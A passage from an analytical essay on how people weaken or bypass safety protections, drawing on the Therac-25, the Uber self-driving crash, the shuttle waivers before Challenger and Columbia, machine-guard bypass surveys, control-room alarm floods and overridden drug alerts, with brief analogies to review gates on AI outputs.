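The Therac-25's operators failed in a different way, by getting used to resuming treatment after a malfunction. The machine often stopped treatments and displayed cryptic malfunction messages, most of which did not signal danger to the patient. For many of these faults, the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key. One operator involved in an overdose later testified that she had become insensitive to the malfunctions. In some of the accidents, an operator pressed the key after the machine had already given an overdose, and it delivered more radiation.

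This is alert fatigue and a habit of overriding, as we would expect from the base-rate arithmetic. An operator who took every message seriously and stopped would have spared patients the further doses, but the first dose could already be an overdose. A hardware interlock would have acted before the beam came on.

The case is also less well documented than its fame suggests. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, notes that no official body ever investigated the accidents, so there is only partial information about how the manufacturer developed and managed the software. It's fairly clear what the designers left out, but harder to establish what they knew about the risk when they did so.

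### Uber's test car

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report describes three protections that Uber had weakened or removed, one of them because of false alarms.

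In Uber's test car, the protection at issue was emergency braking. The software declared an emergency when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or changing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression" and told investigators it had been worried that false alarms would make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The operator was supposed to take over during that second if necessary, but the car did not alert her that it had begun.

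If the hazard was still there once the second had passed, the car braked to its limit only if this would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually. The designers had not provided for hard braking just to make a crash less severe.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it did not detect that she was walking across the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, though Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, waited one second, then sounded the alarm. The car hit her 0.2 seconds later at 39 miles per hour.

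Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour, or $v = 19.3$ metres per second, and the recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact. At a constant deceleration $a$, it needed a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, that is about 27 metres. Since the car could not avoid the collision within its limits, the rule against braking only to reduce severity would have applied at once, and it would still have slowed gently. Without that rule as well, the car would have hit her at somewhere between 30 and 35 miles per hour by a rough calculation, because the limit on changes in braking meant that the brakes took more than a second to reach full force.

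The police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. This leaves almost no margin and assumes that the brakes act instantly. Even so, it suggests that the delay, the cap on braking, the limit on sudden changes and the rule about unavoidable collisions have to be judged together, because the car did almost nothing in an emergency it had detected too late, even though each measure could look like a reasonable way to prevent needless braking.

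A better checker would have helped more than a stricter threshold. Uber later simulated the crash with software that kept a pedestrian's earlier positions and allowed for crossings away from crosswalks. In the simulation, the car started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision. Uber was testing its own repair, but the explanation is convincing because the original software had tracked the woman for more than 4 seconds without correctly predicting her path.

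The second protection was Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the real car was travelling close to 43 miles per hour, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. Still, the evidence that this protection might have prevented the death is stronger than for any other protection missing that night.

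Uber removed the third protection in autumn 2017, when it cut each test car's crew from two people to one. It told investigators that this let it run more cars, and that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person. This is the report's clearest example of the reasoning of someone responsible for a schedule. The lone operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had cameras that could show whether operators were watching the road, but its managers seldom checked the recordings.

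Uber relied on the operator to make up for the delayed braking, then made her job harder. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least reduce the force of the impact. When a gate blocks less, the reviewer behind it has to catch more hazards, but the gate's owners may see that reviewer as a cost to cut.

The one-second delay is the closest of these cases to a loosened gate on an AI system, because emergency braking is a check that can stop an automated system's planned action. However, the engineers built the delay into the design to limit false alarms they were worried about, whereas the pressure described so far comes from people whose work a gate has already blocked. The engineers' worry was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving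 cars between September 2016 and March 2018, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, though that count doesn't show how many of these collisions followed sudden braking. Without a rate of false alarms, it is also impossible to tell whether the delay prevented more harm than it risked.

After the crash, Uber gradually shortened the delay and then removed it. It also raised the limit on sudden changes in braking from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. It changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo to settle which system's braking commands would take priority, so that both could stay on. Engineers could therefore solve the conflict that had justified switching off Volvo's system. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared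 with up to 45 before, so the result shows only that the stricter gate was workable on an easier task.

### Limits of accident reports

Investigators choose their cases by outcome. They can say how often a protection was off when an accident happened, but to know how much the bypass raised the risk, one also needs to know how often it was off when nothing happened. Suppose a protection was off in a share $q$ of accidents and during a share $b$ of all operating time. The accident rate with the protection off, divided by the rate with it on, is

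$$R=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{1-b}{b}.$$

If the protection was off in 60 percent of accidents and also off 60 percent of the time overall, $R$ is 1 and the bypass made no measurable difference. If it was off only 5 percent of the time, accidents were more than 28 times as frequent without it. The accident reports would be the same in both cases. Even a high $R$ would not prove that the bypass caused the accidents, since people may switch protections off mainly when the work is already difficult.

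The three cases provide only limited evidence about $b$. The plans for Chernobyl's turbine tests in 1984 and 1985 also called for disconnecting the emergency cooling, and hardly anyone would know this if the 1986 test had gone well. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but we can't tell from that figure how often the software held back the brakes, or how often it was right to. No one has done a comparable investigation of the treatments in which a Therac-25 operator pressed the key and the patient got the correct dose. Investigators also don't usually write up the days when someone wanted to remove a protection and a colleague refused, so accident reports provide little evidence of how often people keep gates in place under pressure.

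Hindsight can also distort investigators' judgment. Once they know how an accident ended, they notice the decisions that led to it more than the many similar decisions that caused no accident, and a blocked protection is easy to blame. The group's 1986 statement about the turbine signal was plausible, but the group later concluded that it was wrong. Simulations like Volvo's partly address this problem by testing whether the missing protection would have worked instead of assuming it.

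The first account of an accident also depends on who supplies the evidence. Within weeks of the explosion at Chernobyl, a specialist at the Kurchatov Institute, which had scientific responsibility for the reactor, blamed the reactor's design in a letter to the director. Experts at the power ministry reached a similar view by the end of May. In June 1986 the same director chaired two meetings of a state council that, according to the later Soviet commission, reduced the causes to staff errors. The experts who went to Vienna that August did not disclose the defect in the rods. People with the opposite interest also dispute the later account. For example, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, rejected the claim that high coolant flow had made the reactor unstable.

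## Inquiry reports: waived checks before the Challenger and Columbia losses

A safety gate can also weaken when the people in charge of it mostly follow its procedures, if those procedures let them grant exceptions. The best-documented case is NASA's space shuttle program, which lost Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, each with a crew of seven. Before each loss, NASA managers had repeatedly accepted the kind of damage that led to it.

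### Six waivers before Challenger

Each of the shuttle's two boosters consisted of steel segments filled with solid fuel, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against hot gas. The designers didn't expect the gas to reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into one ring. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, responded to such findings by raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

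By 1984, shuttle engineers had calculated that hot gas could erode a booster O-ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a test, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, which left a margin of about 5 percent. In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint that had flown in April and found that the primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches. It had never sealed, and the gas had damaged the backup ring too.

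Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's 1980 definition, the shuttle could not fly until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy described a weaker requirement to the Commission. Before each flight, his project had to show that the latest damage was within its experience and that the earlier analysis still held. This allowed flights to continue while the damage recurred, and each recurrence added to the experience used to judge the next.

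Mulloy could impose the constraint and waive it, and he was also responsible for having the boosters ready to launch. He waived it for six flights in a row, and all six returned safely. He testified that he waived it for Challenger too, but the Commission found no record of this. In December 1985, Thiokol, whose engineers were still looking for a solution, asked Marshall to close its O-ring problems. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, said Marshall wanted long-open problems off the list. Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy called this an error and said it was why the constraint was missing from Challenger's readiness reviews, but the main review had taken place eight days before that entry.

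Mulloy had the authority to grant the waivers, but NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the managers there apparently never heard of this one. The constraint arose from damage to a nozzle joint, while the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint, which workers assembled at the launch site. Enforcing the constraint would have kept Challenger on the ground in January 1986, but if Marshall had repaired only the nozzle joints, the shuttle could later have flown with the same dangerous field joints.

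### From proof of safety to proof of danger

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected temperatures below freezing for the launch the next morning. In a teleconference with NASA that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to follow the metal as a joint opens. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal, a ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes.

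George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer. During it, one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, Thiokol recommended launching.

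Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against the launch, testified that his side had to prove at the meeting that launching was unsafe. Normally, a contractor had to prove that it was safe. Lund testified that he did not notice this reversal until days later, but Hardy remembered an ordinary technical discussion. The Rogers Commission wrote that NASA appeared to demand proof of danger in a separate dispute over ice on the launch pad. The evidence for a reversal in the O-ring dispute is the testimony of Thiokol's staff, which fits the course of the meeting but was given after the accident.

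The reversal matters because it changes what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a launch is acceptable only if the probability of losing the shuttle is below a limit $t$, and the evidence places that probability somewhere between $l$ and $h$. A gate that demands proof of safety opens only if

$$h<t,$$

while a gate that demands proof of danger closes only if

$$l>t.$$

Given the same evidence and the same limit, if $t$ lies between $l$ and $h$, the gate that requires proof of safety stays closed and the gate that requires proof of danger opens. Reversing the burden of proof therefore turns every unknown verdict into an approval. The effect is largest in untried conditions, where there is the least evidence, as with Challenger, whose joints were about 20 degrees colder than any that had flown before.

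The engineers could hardly have met the reversed burden of proof. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that if he had proved all the seals would fail, he would have been wrong, because five of them held. A launch can be far too dangerous even if most of its seals are likely to hold.

They had better evidence than they presented. That night, managers compared temperatures only among flights with damaged seals and saw no pattern. Including the flights without damage reveals one. Field-joint seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest is about 1 in 300. The four cold flights all came after NASA had raised the pressure of a leak test that could itself damage the seals. Among the 15 flights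 since that change, the chance is still only about 1 in 90.

That comparison should have been enough to stop the launch if launching required proof of safety, but it might not have been if stopping required proof of danger, because all four cold flights had returned. The Rogers Commission noted that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference. The officials who made the final launch decision did not know that Thiokol had objected.

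### How little a harmless run proves

Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round is no reason to think the next is safer. We can calculate how much a harmless run does prove. If each exception has the same independent probability $p$ of causing a disaster, $n$ exceptions pass without harm with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that the run fails to rule out at 95 percent confidence is

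$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 20 harmless exceptions this is about 14 percent, since $0.86^{20}$ is about 0.05.

| Run without a disaster | Length | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with the constraint waived, before Challenger's last | 6 | 39% |
| Example above | 20 | 14% |
| All shuttle flights before Challenger's last | 24 | 12% |
| Flights between the two losses | 87 | 3.4% |

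Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent would take 299 harmless exceptions. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* reports two fatal accidents in 113 shuttle flights up to 2003, or about 1.8 percent.

Even these limits are too generous if the next exception is riskier than the earlier ones, as Challenger's cold launch was. They also don't count partial failures, such as a ring that gas has eaten into but that still holds, even though these are signs that something is wrong. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, made this point to Mulloy, arguing that if the prediction for the nozzle joint had proved so badly wrong, he should have suspected the one for the field joint too.

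The same arithmetic applies to overrides. At the hypothetical gate described earlier, only 1.9 percent of blocks were real hazards. Someone who overrides 20 of them at random has about a two in three chance of releasing no hazard. If that happens, overriding will probably look safe to them, but the next block is still 1.9 percent likely to be a real hazard.

### Foam and waivers before Columbia

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. Just over a minute later, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Nobody noticed until staff reviewed the launch photographs the next day, according to a NASA (2013) case study. The damage let hot gas into the wing during re-entry on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up.

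Foam had been coming off the shuttle's external tank for years, in pieces as small as popcorn and as large as a briefcase. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003), engineers at first considered this dangerous because parts of the shuttle's heat protection were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. The original requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam. But shuttles kept returning with damage that technicians could repair, and NASA gradually began treating a violation of a safety requirement as a maintenance matter. In *History As Cause* (2003), the board reported that foam had come off the tank's left bipod ramp on 10 percent of the flights for which there was visible evidence. The board found that NASA had tolerated the problem without sufficient engineering justification.

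By this time NASA had accumulated so many waivers that they were hard to use as a record of risk. Investigators of a serious engine malfunction on a 1999 Columbia launch had warned that the number of waivers and the way NASA approved them hid the accepted risks from shuttle managers. After the 2003 accident, NASA reviewed the waivers and cut them to about 500. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, an article on Space.com, reports that hundreds of waivers were for deficient parts that no longer flew and that others were duplicates. One type of problem could produce hundreds of separate waivers, so their number is a poor measure of danger. But having so many made it harder for managers to find the few that mattered, which is one reason the board wanted an independent technical authority to control them.

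The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also described intense schedule pressure from the space station programme. This pressure may help explain decisions made shortly before and during Columbia's last flight, but it can't explain how NASA first came to accept foam loss, because shuttles were flying with it long before station construction began.

### Gradual acceptance or a knowing trade

In her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained NASA's acceptance of such damage as normalisation of deviance. The history of the O-rings shows the steps:

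1. Engineers find something the design did not allow for, such as gas reaching a seal, and recognise it as a possible danger.
2. They investigate, identify a likely cause and find some remaining margin.
3. A formal review accepts the risk and records the reasons.
4. The shuttle flies and returns, and the damage becomes part of normal experience.
5. When somewhat worse damage appears, people compare it with that experience instead of the original design.

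Each step looks like responsible engineering to the people taking it. Vaughan began by looking for misconduct and chose the three most controversial apparent rule violations to study in depth. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her finding that they complied fully with NASA's rules. She also thought the Commission had misunderstood the formal waiver process.

The rival explanation is that managers knew the joints were dangerous and launched anyway to keep to the schedule. The two explanations imply different remedies. Harsher personal penalties for an accident may deter managers who knowingly risk safety to stay on schedule, but they do little to deter managers who believe an accident won't happen.

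| Evidence from the Rogers Commission | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Thiokol's own analysis in February 1985 called the seal damage undesirable but acceptable | Gradual acceptance, since it came from the specialists |
| In August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol showed NASA headquarters every known case of erosion and concluded that flying was safe | Gradual acceptance, since they were not hiding the damage from headquarters |
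| Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying within past experience | Gradual acceptance, even by a leading critic |
| In March 1983, NASA waived its requirement for a working backup seal less than a week before a launch; two officials said this was so the shuttle could fly, but the man who signed denied it | A knowing trade, though the motive is in dispute |
| Mulloy complained that under Thiokol's temperature limit the shuttle might not fly until April | A knowing trade, though he said he was questioning the data |
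| The Commission found that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer | A knowing trade, though one of them denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him |

Gradual acceptance explains the years before January 1986 better, because the engineers and managers wrote down so much of their reasoning and the engineers agreed with much of it. It explains the night before the launch less well, because by then the specialists no longer considered the risk normal and managers overruled them. Even so, Hardy's refusal to launch against Thiokol's advice would be odd if he had privately believed that the seals would fail. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Commission's verdict as saying that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and only the claim that they had known contradicts Vaughan.

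Schedule pressure can also lead an organisation to accept risk gradually. People in a hurry have a reason to stop investigating once they find a tolerable explanation, so this can happen without anyone deciding to sacrifice safety. This resembles Rasmussen's drift toward the boundary, but Vaughan describes the paperwork that makes each step official.

A formal gate could weaken in the same way if it kept rejecting the same kind of output. At the imaginary laboratory, the verifier might return "unknown" for one family of DNA sequences every week. A manager releases the first order after careful study and the second because the first did no harm, and by the twentieth the release is routine. The parallel doesn't extend to the verifier, which applies the same specification to the twentieth order as to the first. The laboratory may also be worse off than NASA, because eroded O-rings gave NASA's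 engineers physical evidence of how close they had come to a leak, while a released sequence that has done no harm yet may leave none.

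## Surveys and logs: machine guards, control-room alarms and hospital alerts

Surveys and logs can show roughly how often people weaken protections, including when no accident results. Evidence from factories, control rooms and hospitals suggests that people routinely bypass or override protections, but much of it is weaker than the figures quoted from it imply.

### Machine guards

Many machine tools have an interlock on the door. An operator can often bypass it by plugging a spare actuator, the part that normally sits on the door, into the switch. The switch then gives the same signal as when the door is closed. Safety engineers call this "defeating" the safeguard.

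Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, studied how common bypassing machine guards was in German metalworking. They ruled out a full count because inspecting all of the roughly 133,000 metalworking companies covered by the accident insurers would have taken the insurers' staff years. The count would also have required companies to let inspectors see the machines as they normally ran.

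So the researchers asked for estimates instead. In 2004, 940 people filled in a short questionnaire, mostly at training centres. About 65 percent were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were other course participants. On average, they estimated that people had bypassed nearly 37 percent of protective devices, 14 percent permanently and 23 percent temporarily (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006, *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*).

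The companies' own safety specialists gave a lower figure, just under a third. They probably knew their machines better than visiting inspectors did, but they also had more reason to think well of their companies.

Later summaries dropped the word "estimate". KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) presents the 37 percent as shown by the study. *A new app* (2018), from IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, applies "around a third" to stationary machinery in general, although the survey was about metalworking.

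The institute ran a second survey between 2020 and 2022, which also relied on estimates. According to *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published by DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, 839 people took part, most of them workplace safety professionals. They put the share of machines with bypassed safeguards at 27.2 percent, with 10 percent bypassed permanently and 17.2 percent only for certain tasks. Their answers varied widely. The institute recruited participants through trade fairs, seminars, trade journals and social media advertisements, so people already worried about the problem may have been more likely to answer.

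The fall from 37 to 27 percent isn't clear evidence that bypassing became less common, because the first figure is a share of devices and the second a share of machines, and the second survey covered more industries. In wood and metal companies, the closest match to the first survey, the estimate was 39.6 percent of machines. However, 57 percent of the respondents thought that bypassing had declined over the previous decade.

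The two surveys are consistent with either a large fall or a small rise since 2004 in the share of protective devices that operators bypass. If each machine has three devices and operators bypass one of them on 39.6 percent of machines, they bypass 13.2 percent of all devices. If they bypass all three on those machines, the share is 39.6 percent, slightly more than in 2004.

*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) cites a survey by the Swiss accident insurer Suva, which found bypassed devices in half of 300 companies. Because this figure counts companies, a large factory with one bypassed guard counts the same as a workshop with no working guards.

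None of these figures can fill the gap that accident reports leave. The people Apfeld and colleagues questioned attributed nearly a quarter of workplace accidents to bypassing. If we put that into the earlier formula as the share of accidents with the protection off, and 37 percent as the share of operating time, the ratio of accident rates is

$$R=\frac{0.25}{0.75}\cdot\frac{0.63}{0.37}\approx 0.57,$$

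as if machines were safer without their guards. The mistake is in the inputs. Many workplace accidents don't involve a machine, and a guard that somebody bypasses for ten minutes each morning counts towards the 37 percent just as much as one that has been off for years. A log from the door switch wouldn't settle the matter, because a bypassed switch normally looks like a closed door.

### Why operators bypass guards

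Apfeld and colleagues also had inspectors examine 202 cases of bypassing that they found on routine visits or that staff pointed out. Because every case involved a bypass, the sample can't show how common bypassing is, but it does show how and why people did it.

Bypassing a safeguard took about 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of bypasses needed no special effort, such as making or buying a tool. In about 90 percent of cases, staff could undo the bypass quickly, for example before an inspection. The machines were not particularly old, since 58 percent dated from 1995 or later. When people had bypassed a safeguard for one particular task, such as setting up the machine, they left it off during automatic operation more than two thirds of the time.

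About a quarter of the operators said that bypassing safeguards made work faster and raised output. Others wanted a better view of the tool or workpiece. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the machines where people had bypassed safeguards for automatic running or setting up, there was no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working. Those safeguards blocked work they should have allowed. On the other machines, a safe way apparently existed, but people still preferred the bypass.

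Operators also thought bypassing guards was much less dangerous than inspectors did. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors' average rating of the hazard was 4.23 and operators' was 2.53. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to experience, since someone who has often bypassed a guard without injury comes to believe that nothing will ever happen. NASA's managers reasoned the same way when shuttles came back with damaged seals. The researchers treat the inspectors' rating as close to the truth, which is reasonable, though inspectors presumably see more accidents than uneventful shifts.

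The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, commissioned a study of computer-controlled machine tools that found similar reasons for bypassing. HSE summarises the study in *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*. Managers, supervisors and operators regarded bypassing as the norm. They associated it with setting up, testing a new program, clearing metal chips and smoothing rough edges. The study was small, and HSE warns that its findings may not hold across British engineering.

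Procter's *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* gives more of the operators' reasons. Flying chips scratched the clear panels until they were hard to see through, and some large or awkward workpieces didn't fit behind the guard. Experienced operators believed they could work safely without the guard by keeping their distance and running the machine slowly. Some people thought guards were there mainly to protect manufacturers from legal trouble. Procter runs a company that sells machine guards, so he has an interest in recommending better ones, but the complaints are specific enough to be believable.

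If obstruction drives bypassing, people should bypass the most obstructive safeguards most often, and the second German survey fits this prediction. About 45 percent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as interlocked doors, compared with 32 percent for fixed guards and 15 percent for devices such as light barriers, which generally get in the way less. The tasks respondents named most often were clearing faults, setting up and repair, when the operator needs to see the machine move.

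However, the same pattern would appear if doors were easier to bypass than light barriers. Neither survey measured how often guards stopped a machine that was safe to run. Many of an interlocked door's stops are probably false rejections, because it stops the machine whether or not anyone's hand is near the blade.

### Managers who know

In the second survey, 50.7 percent of respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a bypass, and only 16.9 percent could clearly say there had been no such case. DGUV compares companies by these answers.

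| Respondents' reports | Managers tolerated bypassing | Managers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with bypassed safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently bypassed safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Accident caused by bypassing | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* reports a statistically significant correlation between tolerance, bypassing and accidents. Lax managers probably cause some of the bypassing, but the survey asked whether a superior had known about a bypass, and managers have more chances to notice one where bypassing is common. Company size also matters, because small companies had more bypassing and their managers were more likely to know about it. Safeguards were bypassed on an estimated 37.1 percent of machines in companies with fewer than 50 employees and 23.1 percent in large ones. The same person usually answered all the questions, so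 someone with a poor opinion of the company could easily have given a bad answer to each.

DGUV calls the last row of the table an accident rate, but the question was whether such an accident had ever happened, so a company with one accident in thirty years counts the same as a company with one every month. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French occupational-risk body, cites the survey as showing about 10,000 injuries a year from bypassed devices, but the survey's questions could not produce such a number. The figure resembles an older estimate of more than 10,000 accidents and eight deaths in Germany in 2008, which *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* attributes to Apfeld.

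The 202 inspected cases are better evidence about managers, because they concern particular machines. Companies tolerated the bypass in almost 60 percent of these cases and expected operators to use it in about 14 percent. In 19 cases, the machine manufacturer's technicians had shown people how to bypass the guard, and in ten the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a key or code. Most of the operators (83 percent) thought the bypass benefited the company, and a manager who has to meet a production target may well agree.

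### Scoring the incentive to bypass

If people bypass guards that obstruct their work, a designer should be able to identify those guards before the machine is sold. IFA developed a matrix for this, and ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, now includes a method based on it. IFA's *MaSeM* is a web version.

The assessor takes each protective device and each task in turn and works through three questions:

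1. Does the selected operating mode permit the task?
2. Can someone do the task without bypassing the device?
3. What would they gain by bypassing it?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, IFA considers the machine unsafe regardless of the third. Even a minor gain counts as an incentive, and the assessor then ranks its strength. For example, a lathe may allow setting up with the door closed, but if the operator can't see the tool through the panel, bypassing the interlock clearly helps. The designer could improve the view or add a slow mode that is safe with the door open.

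The matrix changes who has to solve the problem, because a guard that stops every dangerous movement can still fail the assessment if it makes a necessary task impossible. The same questions would work for a formal gate. Before switching on its verifier, the imaginary DNA laboratory could list the kinds of sequence its researchers need, check which ones the verifier can approve, and ask what a researcher would gain by using the older, ungated machine.

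There is less evidence that such scores predict behaviour. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a Quebec trial of a related tool for machines already in use. Five safety practitioners in four plants applied it to 18 machines and 37 activities, and gave it an overall satisfaction score of 82 percent. That score measures whether the practitioners liked the tool. They also picked machines whose safeguards people in their plants were already bypassing. A test of prediction would also need machines with intact guards, and the assessors would have to score all the machines without knowing which ones had bypassed safeguards.

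KANBrief recommends that designers first reduce the incentive to bypass, then make bypassing harder, for instance with coded actuators, and use the machine's controls to detect it. This order is sensible because if a coded actuator blocks the only practical way to clear a fault, the operator still has to clear the fault and may take the guard off.

### Alarm floods in control rooms

Operators in refineries and power stations rely on alarms that normally don't stop anything by themselves. An alarm helps only if someone reads it and acts on it, so the number of alarms matters even when each one is accurate.

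Two widely used guides try to define a manageable number. EEMUA 191 comes from an association of industrial equipment users based in Britain, and ISA-18.2 is a standard of the International Society of Automation in the United States. EEMUA 191 gives these benchmarks for a single operator:

| Situation | Alarms | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Fewer than one in 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
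| Normal running | One in 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Normal running | One in 2 minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| Normal running | More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| First 10 minutes of a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| First 10 minutes of a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| First 10 minutes of a major upset | More than 100 | Definitely excessive |

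ISA-18.2 gives similar figures. It treats about 150 alarms a day as very likely acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage, and it classes more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes as a flood. These are rules of thumb, and an operator can handle ten simple alarms more easily than two that require a diagnosis. A daily average can also hide a flood, because a plant with 150 alarms a day meets the daily target even if 100 of them arrive in the same ten minutes.

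The explosion at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994 shows how far a flood of alarms can exceed these limits. HSE published its investigation report in 1997. An electrical storm disrupted the plant that morning. In one unit, a valve stayed shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not get out. The excess eventually overfilled the system that carries waste gas to the flare, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, about five hours after the trouble began. Twenty-six people were injured, none seriously.

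In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one about every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm had taken one person just one minute, the two of them could have dealt with 22. HSE found that there were too many alarms, that they were poorly prioritised, and that the displays gave no good overview of the process. The operators had hours to find the blocked valve, so the number of alarms in the last 11 minutes was not the only reason they missed it.

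When one fault disturbs a whole plant, most of the alarms can be true but useless, because they report consequences of the same fault. The queue model fits this problem better than the base-rate arithmetic about false alarms, because past a certain alarm rate even careful operators have to ignore some alarms.

A gate with human reviewers could fail in the same way even if it rarely blocked safe work. At a 0.4 percent false rejection rate, the invented gate blocks about 50 outputs a day, which a reviewer can easily check if they are spread over a shift. If one faulty rule blocks 50 outputs in ten minutes, the reviewer has 12 seconds for each. Grouping blocks with the same cause would help more than making the checker slightly more accurate.

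### Overridden drug alerts

Hospitals have better logs. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's record and may display an alert about an allergy, an interaction with another drug, a duplicate prescription or a dose unsuitable for a patient with weak kidneys. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, often after choosing a reason from a list, and the system records the choice.

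Papers on drug alerts often state that clinicians override 49 to 96 percent of them, citing various sources for the range. It comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, which covered 17 papers. The two numbers are the lowest and highest rates the reviewers found across studies of different systems and kinds of alert. The software studied is now at least twenty years old. The reviewers warned that overriding may often be justified.

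Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, analysed 157,483 alerts and found that clinicians overrode 52.6 percent of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about 53 percent appropriate. If the sample was typical, clinicians inappropriately overrode roughly a quarter of all alerts.

The average hides large differences between types of alert. The reviewers considered 92 percent of the overrides of allergy alerts appropriate, but only 12 percent of the overrides of kidney-function alerts. Clinicians overrode both types at almost the same rate, 77 and 78 percent, so a hospital that looked only at override rates would have no reason to treat them differently.

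*Prospective Evaluation of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Over-Rides in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Amato and colleagues, 2018) also covers what happened to the patients. The researchers judged 81.6 percent of 2,448 overrides appropriate. They found 2.74 actual or potential harms from drugs per 100 appropriate overrides and 16.5 per 100 inappropriate ones. By those figures, less than a fifth of the overrides were inappropriate, but they accounted for about 58 percent of these harms.

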